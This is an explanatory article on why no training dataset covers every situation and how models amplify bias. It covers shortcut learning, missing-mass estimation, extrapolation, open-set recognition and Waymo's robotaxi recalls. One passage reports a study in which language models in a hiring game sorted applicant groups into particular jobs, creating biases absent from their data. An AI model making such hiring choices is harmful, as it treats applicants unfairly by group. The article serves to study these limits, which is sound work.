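# The limits of training data: why no dataset covers every situation, and how AI systems amplify bias

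## What training data, coverage and bias mean

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A spam filter can be built from messages that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and a chatbot from a very large body of text. These examples are the program's training data. Every such collection is finite, and has omissions and skews that come from where, when and why somebody put it together.

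Coverage is the extent to which training data represent the situations a system will meet in use. One open question is whether any dataset could represent them all. Training data also often link a group with an outcome, such as women with low ratings for a job, and some models link the two more strongly than their data do. Researchers call this bias amplification, and they want to know why it happens and how to prevent it.

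### Fitting a model and testing it

A model is a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. Training gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer (the loss), and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this across the whole dataset, often many times. For a photo classifier, the right answer is a label that a person supplied, such as "cow". For a language model, it is the next word or word fragment in the text. Chatbots then go through post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of raw text into an assistant.

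Developers want models to generalize, which means behaving correctly on examples that were not in the training data. A good fit to the training data is weak evidence of this, and Seldin (2025) uses an analogy to explain why in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A coach has to send one archer to a competition and lets each candidate shoot once. If 500 poor archers turn up, each with a 1% chance of hitting the bullseye, the chance that at least one of them hits it is above 99%, and the coach may well pick that one. Training likewise selects one set of parameters, out of an enormous number, because it did well on particular examples, and some of that success is luck.

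So developers hold examples back. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual split: training data to fit the model, validation data to compare different versions of it, and a test set that nobody touches until the end. The average error on the test set is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, and the sum runs over the n test examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ. It serves as an estimate of the expected error on a new case, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

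*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions that together justify inferring the second quantity from the first. The test examples must be independent of the model, so it can't have been trained on them. They must be drawn independently from a single distribution, which describes how often each kind of example occurs. There must also be enough of them. At an error rate of 5%, for example, a test set of 1,000 photographs gives an estimate accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points either way. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, but the margins of error are wider.

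Most problems come from the condition about the distribution. In practice, developers assume that training examples, test examples and the cases a model meets in use are all independent draws from the same distribution. When that is true, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out, every correlation in the training data also appears in the test data in the same form. So a test set taken from the same collection as the training set cannot reveal that a model depends on a correlation peculiar to that collection.

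### A classifier that reads the background

Waterbirds is a standard dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Classifying the images by background alone would therefore give the right answer for 95% of these images.

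Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an ordinary image network on all 4,795 photographs. It classified 93.6% of the test photographs correctly, but its accuracy in the group where it did worst (worst-group accuracy) was only 74.9%. They then removed the 240 mismatched photographs, a twentieth of the training set, and trained again. Overall accuracy fell to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the remaining 4,555 photographs, the background always matches the type of bird, so a network could classify them all correctly by looking at either one. A network that looked only at the background would also have scored perfectly on a test set held back from those photographs.

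The background here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. The shortcut becomes apparent under distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use.

Photographs of real scenes give results similar to those from artificial images with pasted birds. In an experiment with cows and birds in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), test accuracy was 59.9% when the background was correlated with the animal in the training data, and 80.2% when the training data had every combination of animal and background in equal numbers. Wildlife cameras allow a cleaner field test because each one photographs the same spot for months. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used twenty cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier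 on pictures from some of them. The classifier got 19% of new pictures wrong at the cameras used in training and 41% at the others, with the same species in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut both error rates by more than half, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the cameras not used in training.

Accuracy can fall much more when a model is used farther from where its training pictures were taken. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a model adapted to African wildlife pictures scored 84.77% on pictures from Africa and 16.17% on pictures from America, where the mix of species and the scenery both differ. Such large losses are not inevitable. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) tested three recent classifiers, two of which he had adapted to British wildlife, on 1,850 British pictures from contributors with no images in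 his training archive. All three identified about 90% correctly when he scored them on equally coarse labels.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift, where the same kinds of example occur in different proportions, from domain shift, where examples come from a new source. The bird photographs are an example of subpopulation shift. A collection of tissue slides is an example of domain shift, because the training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides come from a fourth, which may stain its samples differently. Shift also occurs when the world changes after the data are collected. For example, a model of shoppers' behaviour becomes less accurate as the shoppers age.

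Coverage is a matter of degree, and it varies with the task even for a single model. Roder and Schweighofer also tested CLIP, a general model trained on images paired with text, without training it on their photographs. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.5% on the birds, but between 79.6% and 92.4% on similar tests with four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They attribute the difference to the many dog pictures in such models' training data and to a weaker association between dogs and backgrounds.

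### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning that a method's results miss the truth in the same direction each time it is repeated. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an opinion survey run only through workplaces, which leaves out the unemployed. Systematic error doesn't necessarily treat anyone unfairly. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) notes that badly calibrated sensors on factory machines also produce it.

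Bias can also mean a preference built into the learner, and no learner works without one. Countless rules fit any finite set of examples, so the learner needs something besides the examples to choose among them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued for such built-in assumptions in 1980. Emory and Grossman give the example of autocorrect, which is useful because it favours "the" over "teh". A built-in preference can also do harm. Once the mismatched bird photographs were gone, the data favoured neither the bird nor the background, and the well-known tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features probably tipped the choice towards the background.

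In public debate the word usually means an unfair skew between groups of people. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Emory and Grossman mark this meaning off from mere preference with a weighted die. A gambler who secretly rolls one cheats the other players. Pupils whose teacher rewards the whole class for rolling sixes, and allows any means, can make an identical die and cheat nobody. If that is right, inspecting a model will not by itself settle whether its tendencies are unfair, because the answer depends partly on what people use it for and what they know about it. (Engineers also call certain constants inside a neural network "biases". That usage has nothing to do with fairness.)

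### How a skew gets into the data

Data bias is a systematic skew in a dataset that affects how groups of people are represented or judged. It can arise even when engineers are careful. Bano and Zowghi (2026), of the Australian science agency CSIRO, stress that data are never a neutral record, since people decide what to collect and how to label it before a model produces anything. Suresh and Guttag identify six sources of harm in machine learning, three of which concern the data themselves.

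Historical bias is the accurate reflection of past or present inequality in data. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that matched that share would return almost only men. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias. This example counts against their claim, at least if statistical bias means a departure from the facts, because the search results would match the facts. The objection to those results is moral, and more accurate measurement would not resolve it.

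Representation bias arises when a group has too few examples. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India and Pakistan. Even a perfectly random sample can lead to this bias. A group that forms 5% of the population will form about 5% of the sample, and a model is likely to be less reliable for that group because it has fewer examples to learn from. In a camera study by Schneider and colleagues, which Fergus summarises, the classifier recognised an average of 97% of the pictures for kinds of animal with more than 1,000 training images. For those with fewer than 500, the average was 75%, with wide variation from one kind to the next.

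Measurement bias arises when the recorded label is a poor measure of what matters. For example, arrests often stand in for crimes, but police who patrol minority districts more heavily will record more arrests there for the same amount of crime.

A remedy for one source of bias can be useless against another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds more pictures of women to the data, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on scores from human assessors, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He copies her method and adds many more women scored by the same assessors, but nothing changes because the fault is in the scores used as labels, not in a shortage of women in the data.

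### What a model does with a skew

Suppose assessors judge 100 women and 100 men for a job and mark 30 of the women and 60 of the men as suitable. The base rate, which is how common the outcome is within a group, is 30% for women and 60% for men. A model that approves 30 women and 60 men reproduces this skew. A model that approves 15 women and 75 men amplifies it, because the gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 60. If the assessors had marked 45 people in each group as suitable and the model still approved 30 women and 60 men, it would have created a skew that was not in the data.

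A model can reproduce a skew while agreeing with every label, so a perfect test score does not rule this out. To amplify the skew, however, the model must disagree with some of the labels. In the example, it must have rejected at least 15 women whom the assessors approved, and approved at least 15 men whom they did not.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured social biases in more than 780 versions of language models saved during training. The biases emerged very early in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. They stayed stable overall through post-training, though some types shifted slightly. This suggests that the biases originate in pre-training, but it doesn't show whether the models reproduced the skews in the text or amplified them. Determining that would require measuring both the text and the outputs.

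*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can also create a skew themselves. The researchers had language models play a 40-round hiring game. In each round the model filled one job, choosing among applicants from four invented peoples, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. The model wasn't told that every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job. The researchers scored the hires on an index that is 0 when each group's hires are spread evenly over four classes of job and 2 when each group ends up in a single class. Random hiring scored 0.25, human players 0.84, and the leading models of the time 1.39 on average. Which groups got which jobs varied from one run to the next, so the pattern came mostly from chance successes early in the game rather than from associations in the training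 data.

The set-up made this result somewhat more likely. When nine hires in ten succeed, repeating an early success usually works, so there is little reason to try anyone else. With a success rate of 10%, the models generally sorted the groups less, though most still sorted them more than random hiring would.

A model can also pick up a bias from evidence that does not support it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) showed GPT-4o and Qwen reports of other people's behaviour that clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The models leaned towards the reported behaviour anyway. The study concerns biases in economic choice, not between groups, but the researchers conclude more broadly that scientific papers describing human biases may pass those biases on to models trained on the papers.

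A group with few examples is one kind of gap in coverage, and it can lead a classifier to amplify bias. An ordinary classifier still returns an answer for members of that group, using whatever patterns it has learned. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, contains very few blond men, and according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, models trained on it to recognise blond hair typically use the person's sex as a clue. Suppose such a collection has 1,000 men, 20 of them blond. If a classifier finds only 10 of the 20 and makes no other mistakes about men or women, 2% of the men are blond in the data but only 1% are in the outputs, so the outputs link sex and hair colour more strongly than the data did.

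## Why a finite dataset leaves situations out

Developers who know about a gap in coverage, such as the shortage of blond men in CelebA, can collect more examples to fill it. Four arguments about whether this could ever fill every gap concern the number of possible situations, the rarity of most of them, the geometry of high-dimensional data, and changes in the world after collection ends. They support different conclusions, and none proves by itself that a model will get an unfamiliar case wrong.

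### The number of combinations

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, imagine a graphics program that draws pictures of a single object. It has 13 settings, among them the position of the camera, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the number of different pictures is

1,000¹³ = 10³⁹.

At 30 images a second, a person sees an estimated 10⁹ a year, so seeing all 10³⁹ of these images would take 10³⁰ years. Real scenes vary even more. A second object with 13 settings of its own would raise the total to 10⁷⁸, and one object can hide part of another in a huge number of ways.

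The total depends heavily on how finely one divides the settings. Two pictures whose lighting differs by a thousandth of the possible range look the same to most people. With only five values per setting, there are 5¹³ pictures, or about 1.2 billion, and collections of images from the web have reached that size. But adding the second object raises the total to about 1.5 × 10¹⁸, so a coarser division only delays the point at which the total becomes unmanageable.

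However, a model may not need to see every combination. A set of 1,000 pictures can show every value of every setting once, if each picture uses a new value for all 13. A model that had learned what each setting does on its own could then handle the remaining combinations. Yuille and Liu expected this ability to be part of the solution, but they doubted that the neural networks of 2018 had it. One reason was that a network's score for finding a sofa in a computer-generated room ranged from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0 depending on the camera angle. Researchers have since tested this doubt with experiments on unseen combinations.

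Yuille and Liu also make an exception for tasks with little variation. In medical scans, for example, the pancreas always lies close to the duodenum, and they expected neural networks to do very well on such images. The exception holds better for anatomy than for equipment, because equipment varies from one hospital to another. The argument from counting is therefore strongest for tasks where many things vary independently, such as interpreting video of a street.

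### Rare kinds and the missing mass

The harm from omitting situations depends on how often they occur, which a count of possible combinations ignores. In many fields, a few kinds of thing are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the total. Statisticians call this a long-tailed distribution. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) found this pattern in photographs of birds from around the world, in the street trees of Pasadena and in a public archive of plant and animal sightings. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that web text has the same distribution and that language models still persistently fail on facts that rarely appear in it.

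The missing mass measures what a dataset omits. It is the probability that the next example will be of a kind absent from the data so far. If pₛ is the probability of kind s, then

M₀ = Σ pₛ, summed over the kinds that the dataset does not contain.

Nobody can calculate this directly, because it requires the probabilities of things that nobody has recorded. It can still be estimated by a method that, as Skorski (2021) recounts in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, goes back to the codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. For a dataset of n examples, the Good-Turing estimate is

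M̂₀ = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

The Good-Turing estimate is the share of examples in a dataset whose kind occurs exactly once. If any one of these were removed, the rest of the dataset would contain nothing of its kind, so their share estimates the chance that the next example will be of a new kind. On average the estimate is too high, but by no more than 1/n, where n is the number of examples. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) lists this shrinking bias among the estimate's advantages.

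Suppose a million rare kinds of situation each have a probability of 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, so that together they make up 1% of all cases. Suppose the other 99% belong to common kinds that any large dataset contains. The chance that a particular rare kind is missing from n independent examples is (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ, which gives the following averages.

| Examples collected | Rare kinds still missing | Share of all cases unseen in kind |
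|---|---|---|
| 10 million | about 905,000 | 0.90% |
| 100 million | about 368,000 | 0.37% |
| 1 billion | about 45 | 0.00005% |

Ten million examples barely reduce the original 1%. About 90,500 of the rare kinds will have appeared exactly once, and dividing that number by ten million gives 0.90%, so a developer who had never heard of the million kinds could still estimate how much was missing. A billion examples cover nearly everything, and enough data will eventually cover any fixed list of kinds. A long tail requires far more data, because it also includes kinds a hundred times rarer than those with a probability of one in a hundred million.

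Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives an example with 50,000 kinds of example, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% will be the only one of their kind, so by the Good-Turing estimate, about 17% of new examples would be of a kind the sample lacks. The same frequencies imply that roughly 37,000 of the 50,000 kinds would be missing from the sample. Ten times as much data would reduce the share of new examples of a missing kind to about 2.4%, but only because this list ends at 50,000, and nobody knows where the list ends for real data.

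A catalogue of what has turned up so far can look complete even when much is missing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts a 1976 analysis that used the counts of rare words in Shakespeare's works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used in them.

These figures depend on what counts as a kind. No two photographs match in every pixel, so if only identical pictures count as the same kind, almost every new photograph is a new kind and the missing mass is close to 100%. If all pictures of animals count as one kind, it may be close to zero. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies a version of the problem that counts near matches, estimating the probability that a new example will fall close to some value that has occurred exactly k times, where k is at least 1. He proves that the worst-case error is of the same order as when only exact matches count, whatever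 notion of closeness one picks. One has to pick it in advance, though, and the mathematics does not determine which one suits a given task.

The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that examples are independent, which is not true of text. *Forking* (2026) tested the estimate on about 50 million word fragments of training text and a similar amount of fresh text, counting how often a passage continued in a way that it never had in the training text. The estimate was too low even when both portions came from the training text, so a difference between the two bodies of text cannot be the whole explanation. The estimate was probably too low partly because writers repeat themselves. An unusual name may occur five times in one document and nowhere else, so it does not count as something seen once.

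The missing mass is also hard to estimate when it is very small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass is accurate in relative terms for every distribution. A developer may learn that the missing mass is tiny but not whether it is one in a million or one in a billion. That difference matters to the operator of a robotaxi fleet that drives many millions of miles.

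AI systems also tend to do poorly on kinds of things that appear only a few times in their training data. Van Horn and Perona trained a network to tell 1,000 species of bird apart. It identified 71.5% of test pictures correctly when it was trained on 100 photographs of each species, and 33.2% when it was trained on ten. Adding photographs of a few common species barely improved its accuracy on the others.

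Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar dependence in models much larger than that 2017 network. They counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Each equal gain in performance required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds ten points of accuracy, adding another ten requires a total of 10,000. The pattern persisted after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. They also found that the same concepts tended to be rare in all the collections, even though different teams had assembled and filtered them differently. Collecting more from the web therefore mostly adds examples of what is already common.

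### Points outside the data

A case that no dataset contains may still differ only slightly from cases that datasets do contain. Researchers have tried to make this precise by treating each example as a point in space. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a point with 784 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel. The convex hull of a dataset is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By a common definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. Many researchers had assumed that models interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

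Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in realistic data the first almost never happens. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

and approaches 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and for 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷.

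A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the others in at least one direction. With hundreds of dimensions, there are so many directions that nearly every point is the most extreme in one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) describes this in terms of volume, most of which lies near a shape's boundary in high dimensions. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume, so hardly any points lie deep inside.

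Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent each image and tested random subsets of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) tested two smaller datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, and found that every test image fell outside the hull of its training set.

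Yet networks classify most of these test images correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull does little to predict how well a model will do, and they call for a better definition of extrapolation. Almost every new case lies outside the hull, including the cases on which models succeed, so being outside it cannot explain why they fail on others.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that earlier work used the wrong space to measure whether test images fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose the examples lie along a curved line. A new point halfway between two of them along the curve is off the straight line joining them, so it counts as outside their hull even though it lies between them on the curve. He compressed the internal representations of several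 networks and found that eight numbers per image, or even four, were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that whether a test image lay inside the hull was a poor guide to whether the network would classify it correctly. A better guide was how close the image was to particular training examples, with closer images more likely to be classified correctly. Yousefzadeh likewise distinguishes moderate extrapolation, where a new image still belongs to the task, from leaving the task entirely, such as giving a shoe classifier a liver scan. In his collection of everyday objects, even the most distant test image was outside the hull by only about a quarter of the hull's width.

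The word "extrapolation" can therefore mislead. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns in his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that failure is "almost guaranteed" when a model extrapolates. He defines extrapolating loosely, as receiving an input unlike the training data. This makes the warning more plausible than it would be if extrapolating meant leaving the convex hull, which the results on test images would contradict. But whether the warning holds under his definition depends on how one measures likeness.

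### What appears after collection ends

The world also keeps changing after a dataset's collectors stop. People invent products and coin words, new diseases spread, and parliaments amend laws, and the dataset contains none of these later changes.

The Good-Turing estimate cannot detect such changes because it assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. No chest scan from 2018 showed COVID-19, so analyzing any number of them could not have shown how common the disease would be in 2020.

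Many classifiers also cannot flag an input as new. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to the closed-set assumption, which Scheirer and colleagues described in 2013. Under this assumption, every class a model will encounter in use was on its list during training. A classifier with the labels "cat" and "dog" typically divides a total probability of 100% between the two. Given a picture of a toaster, it must still divide 100% between cat and dog, and it may assign nearly all of it to one label and so appear confident. The open-set assumption allows for classes that are not on the list, and a model built on it should be able to reject an input as unknown.

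Lengthening the list does not solve this, because the set of unknown classes is unbounded. Any finite list omits some existing things, and people will keep making new ones. Miller and colleagues studied models such as CLIP, which compare a picture with any set of labels that a user types in. These models have learned from a large part of the web, but they still have this problem because the user's list is finite. When the researchers lengthened the list, the models made more mistakes, because there were more wrong answers to choose from.

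In another test, the researchers gave six of these models 50,000 pictures twice, first with all 1,000 labels and then with the correct label removed, so that every answer in the second round had to be wrong. A model that could tell when the right label was missing would have been much less confident the second time. The researchers set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers. Only 46% to 58% of the answers above it were correct, depending on the model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test measured how well they noticed a missing label, not how well they recognised objects.

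Sometimes the right answer changes while the case stays the same. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a cough, which today usually means a cold but during the pandemic suggested COVID-19. Similarly, the correct answer to a tax question can change the day an amendment takes effect. A dataset may contain thousands of copies of that question with the old answer, and in that case better coverage of the past makes an error more likely.

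Developers can retrain a model on newer data or let it look up current documents while it works. Both shorten the delay, but neither helps with something that nobody has yet written down or photographed. How long a model stays useful without updates depends on its subject. The rules of arithmetic don't change, and handwritten digits change very slowly, so Valdenegro-Toro's claim that a model left alone will decline until its predictions are "basically random" is too strong as a general rule.

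### When a gap becomes an error

No dataset can include every situation. Whether a model fails on a situation missing from the data depends largely on whether its training examples contain any clue to the answer.

Knowing the birthdays of a million people does not help anyone work out another person's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of facts that appear once in a dataset to estimate how many do not appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (a language model before post-training) should give false answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays, because it can only guess among 365 dates for the birthdays missing from its data.

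The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur in its training data. Only false statements count as errors. A model that replied "I don't know" whenever a gap in the data left it without the answer would avoid these errors, so Kalai and colleagues reject the view that such falsehoods are inevitable.

At the other extreme, some mathematical functions, called *holomorphic*, are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values elsewhere. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that a neural network can learn such functions accurately even for inputs outside the region its training data came from. How far outside depends on how smooth the function is. Within that limit, the guarantee holds for rare inputs as well as common ones.

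Most practical tasks fall somewhere between the two. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway can work out what to do from experience with other obstacles, but no amount of driving elsewhere will teach them what an unfamiliar local road sign means. A situation's absence from the data is therefore a reason to test a model on it, but does not predict how the model will perform.

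## Rare situations on the road, and how much testing can show

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so most drivers never meet an event that occurs once in 10 million miles. A large fleet of driverless taxis meets such events regularly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, its cars would meet a one-in-10-million-mile event about every five weeks.

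Waymo has to report safety defects to NHTSA, and its reports describe what its cars did in several unusual situations. Waymo owns the whole fleet and handles the resulting recalls by installing new software or limiting where and when the cars may drive, rather than sending them to a workshop.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles, which could stop for such a bus and then start moving again while the bus was still signalling.

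Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This did not conflict with stopping for school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting at a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

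Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix so that the software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying still. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed five violations that happened after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix.

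The fix did not end the problem, but it may have made violations less frequent. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA's first investigation continued for almost a year after the fix, so there was far more time for later incidents to accumulate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

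At least one of the later incidents happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to remote assistance staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

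### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio (TTNews, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*) came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads its software could slow for a flooded lane without stopping, a defect it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

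That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy makes the cars less likely to encounter a flood but does not change how they respond to one, so it depends on Waymo knowing in advance where the water will be. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in May. Waymo filed its report about two weeks after the incident, too soon to show whether the restrictions had worked.

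### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had the most trouble with roadworks. It recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six of these entries happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane.

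Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software in June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

Eight more closed-lane incidents happened between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered coned-off lanes days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited cars repeatedly entering construction zones despite corrective actions.

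Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too and filed a further recall covering 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury. Waymo filed a separate recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

After the June update, eight incidents still occurred in little more than five weeks. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, these counts cannot show whether the update lowered the rate of such errors.

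### What the recalls show about coverage

Waymo does not blame its training data in any of the three detailed recall reports, which cover school buses, floodwater and construction zones. It left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank each time, so these recalls are not proof that a dataset lacked examples.

A shortage of training pictures is unlikely to explain two of the cases. The cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the school buses, and the car in San Antonio had detected the water, so the error was in the choice of action. A gap in coverage is a more plausible explanation for the construction-zone recall, since Waymo names failure to recognise the zone as one possible reason, along with giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

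The recalls also show how specific a "situation" can be. School buses are common, and so are vehicles that need room to pass, but the error arose when the software treated a stationary bus as a vehicle that the car was holding up. A developer could have had thousands of recordings of school buses but few in which that mistake mattered. The previous software release had handled the same kind of stop without this error, so coverage that was adequate for one version may be inadequate for the next.

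### How much a clean record proves

Testing can miss the same rare situations as the training data, because test drives are also a finite sample. A situation too rare to appear in the training data will probably be missing from a test of similar size. There is a statistical limit to what a test without failures can establish.

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a certain failure in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without that failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

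(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. So if a car passes 300 school buses correctly, we can be 95% confident only that it fails at fewer than about one bus in 100.

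Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower rate requires

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

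Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²). At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 85 years at two million miles a week. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

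These calculations were published when test fleets were small, and driving 275 million miles is now feasible. Even if Waymo had never driven more than two million miles a week, its total would have been about 240 million by the end of November 2026, and its fleet has grown. But the calculations also assume that all the miles test the same system under the conditions in which people will use it.

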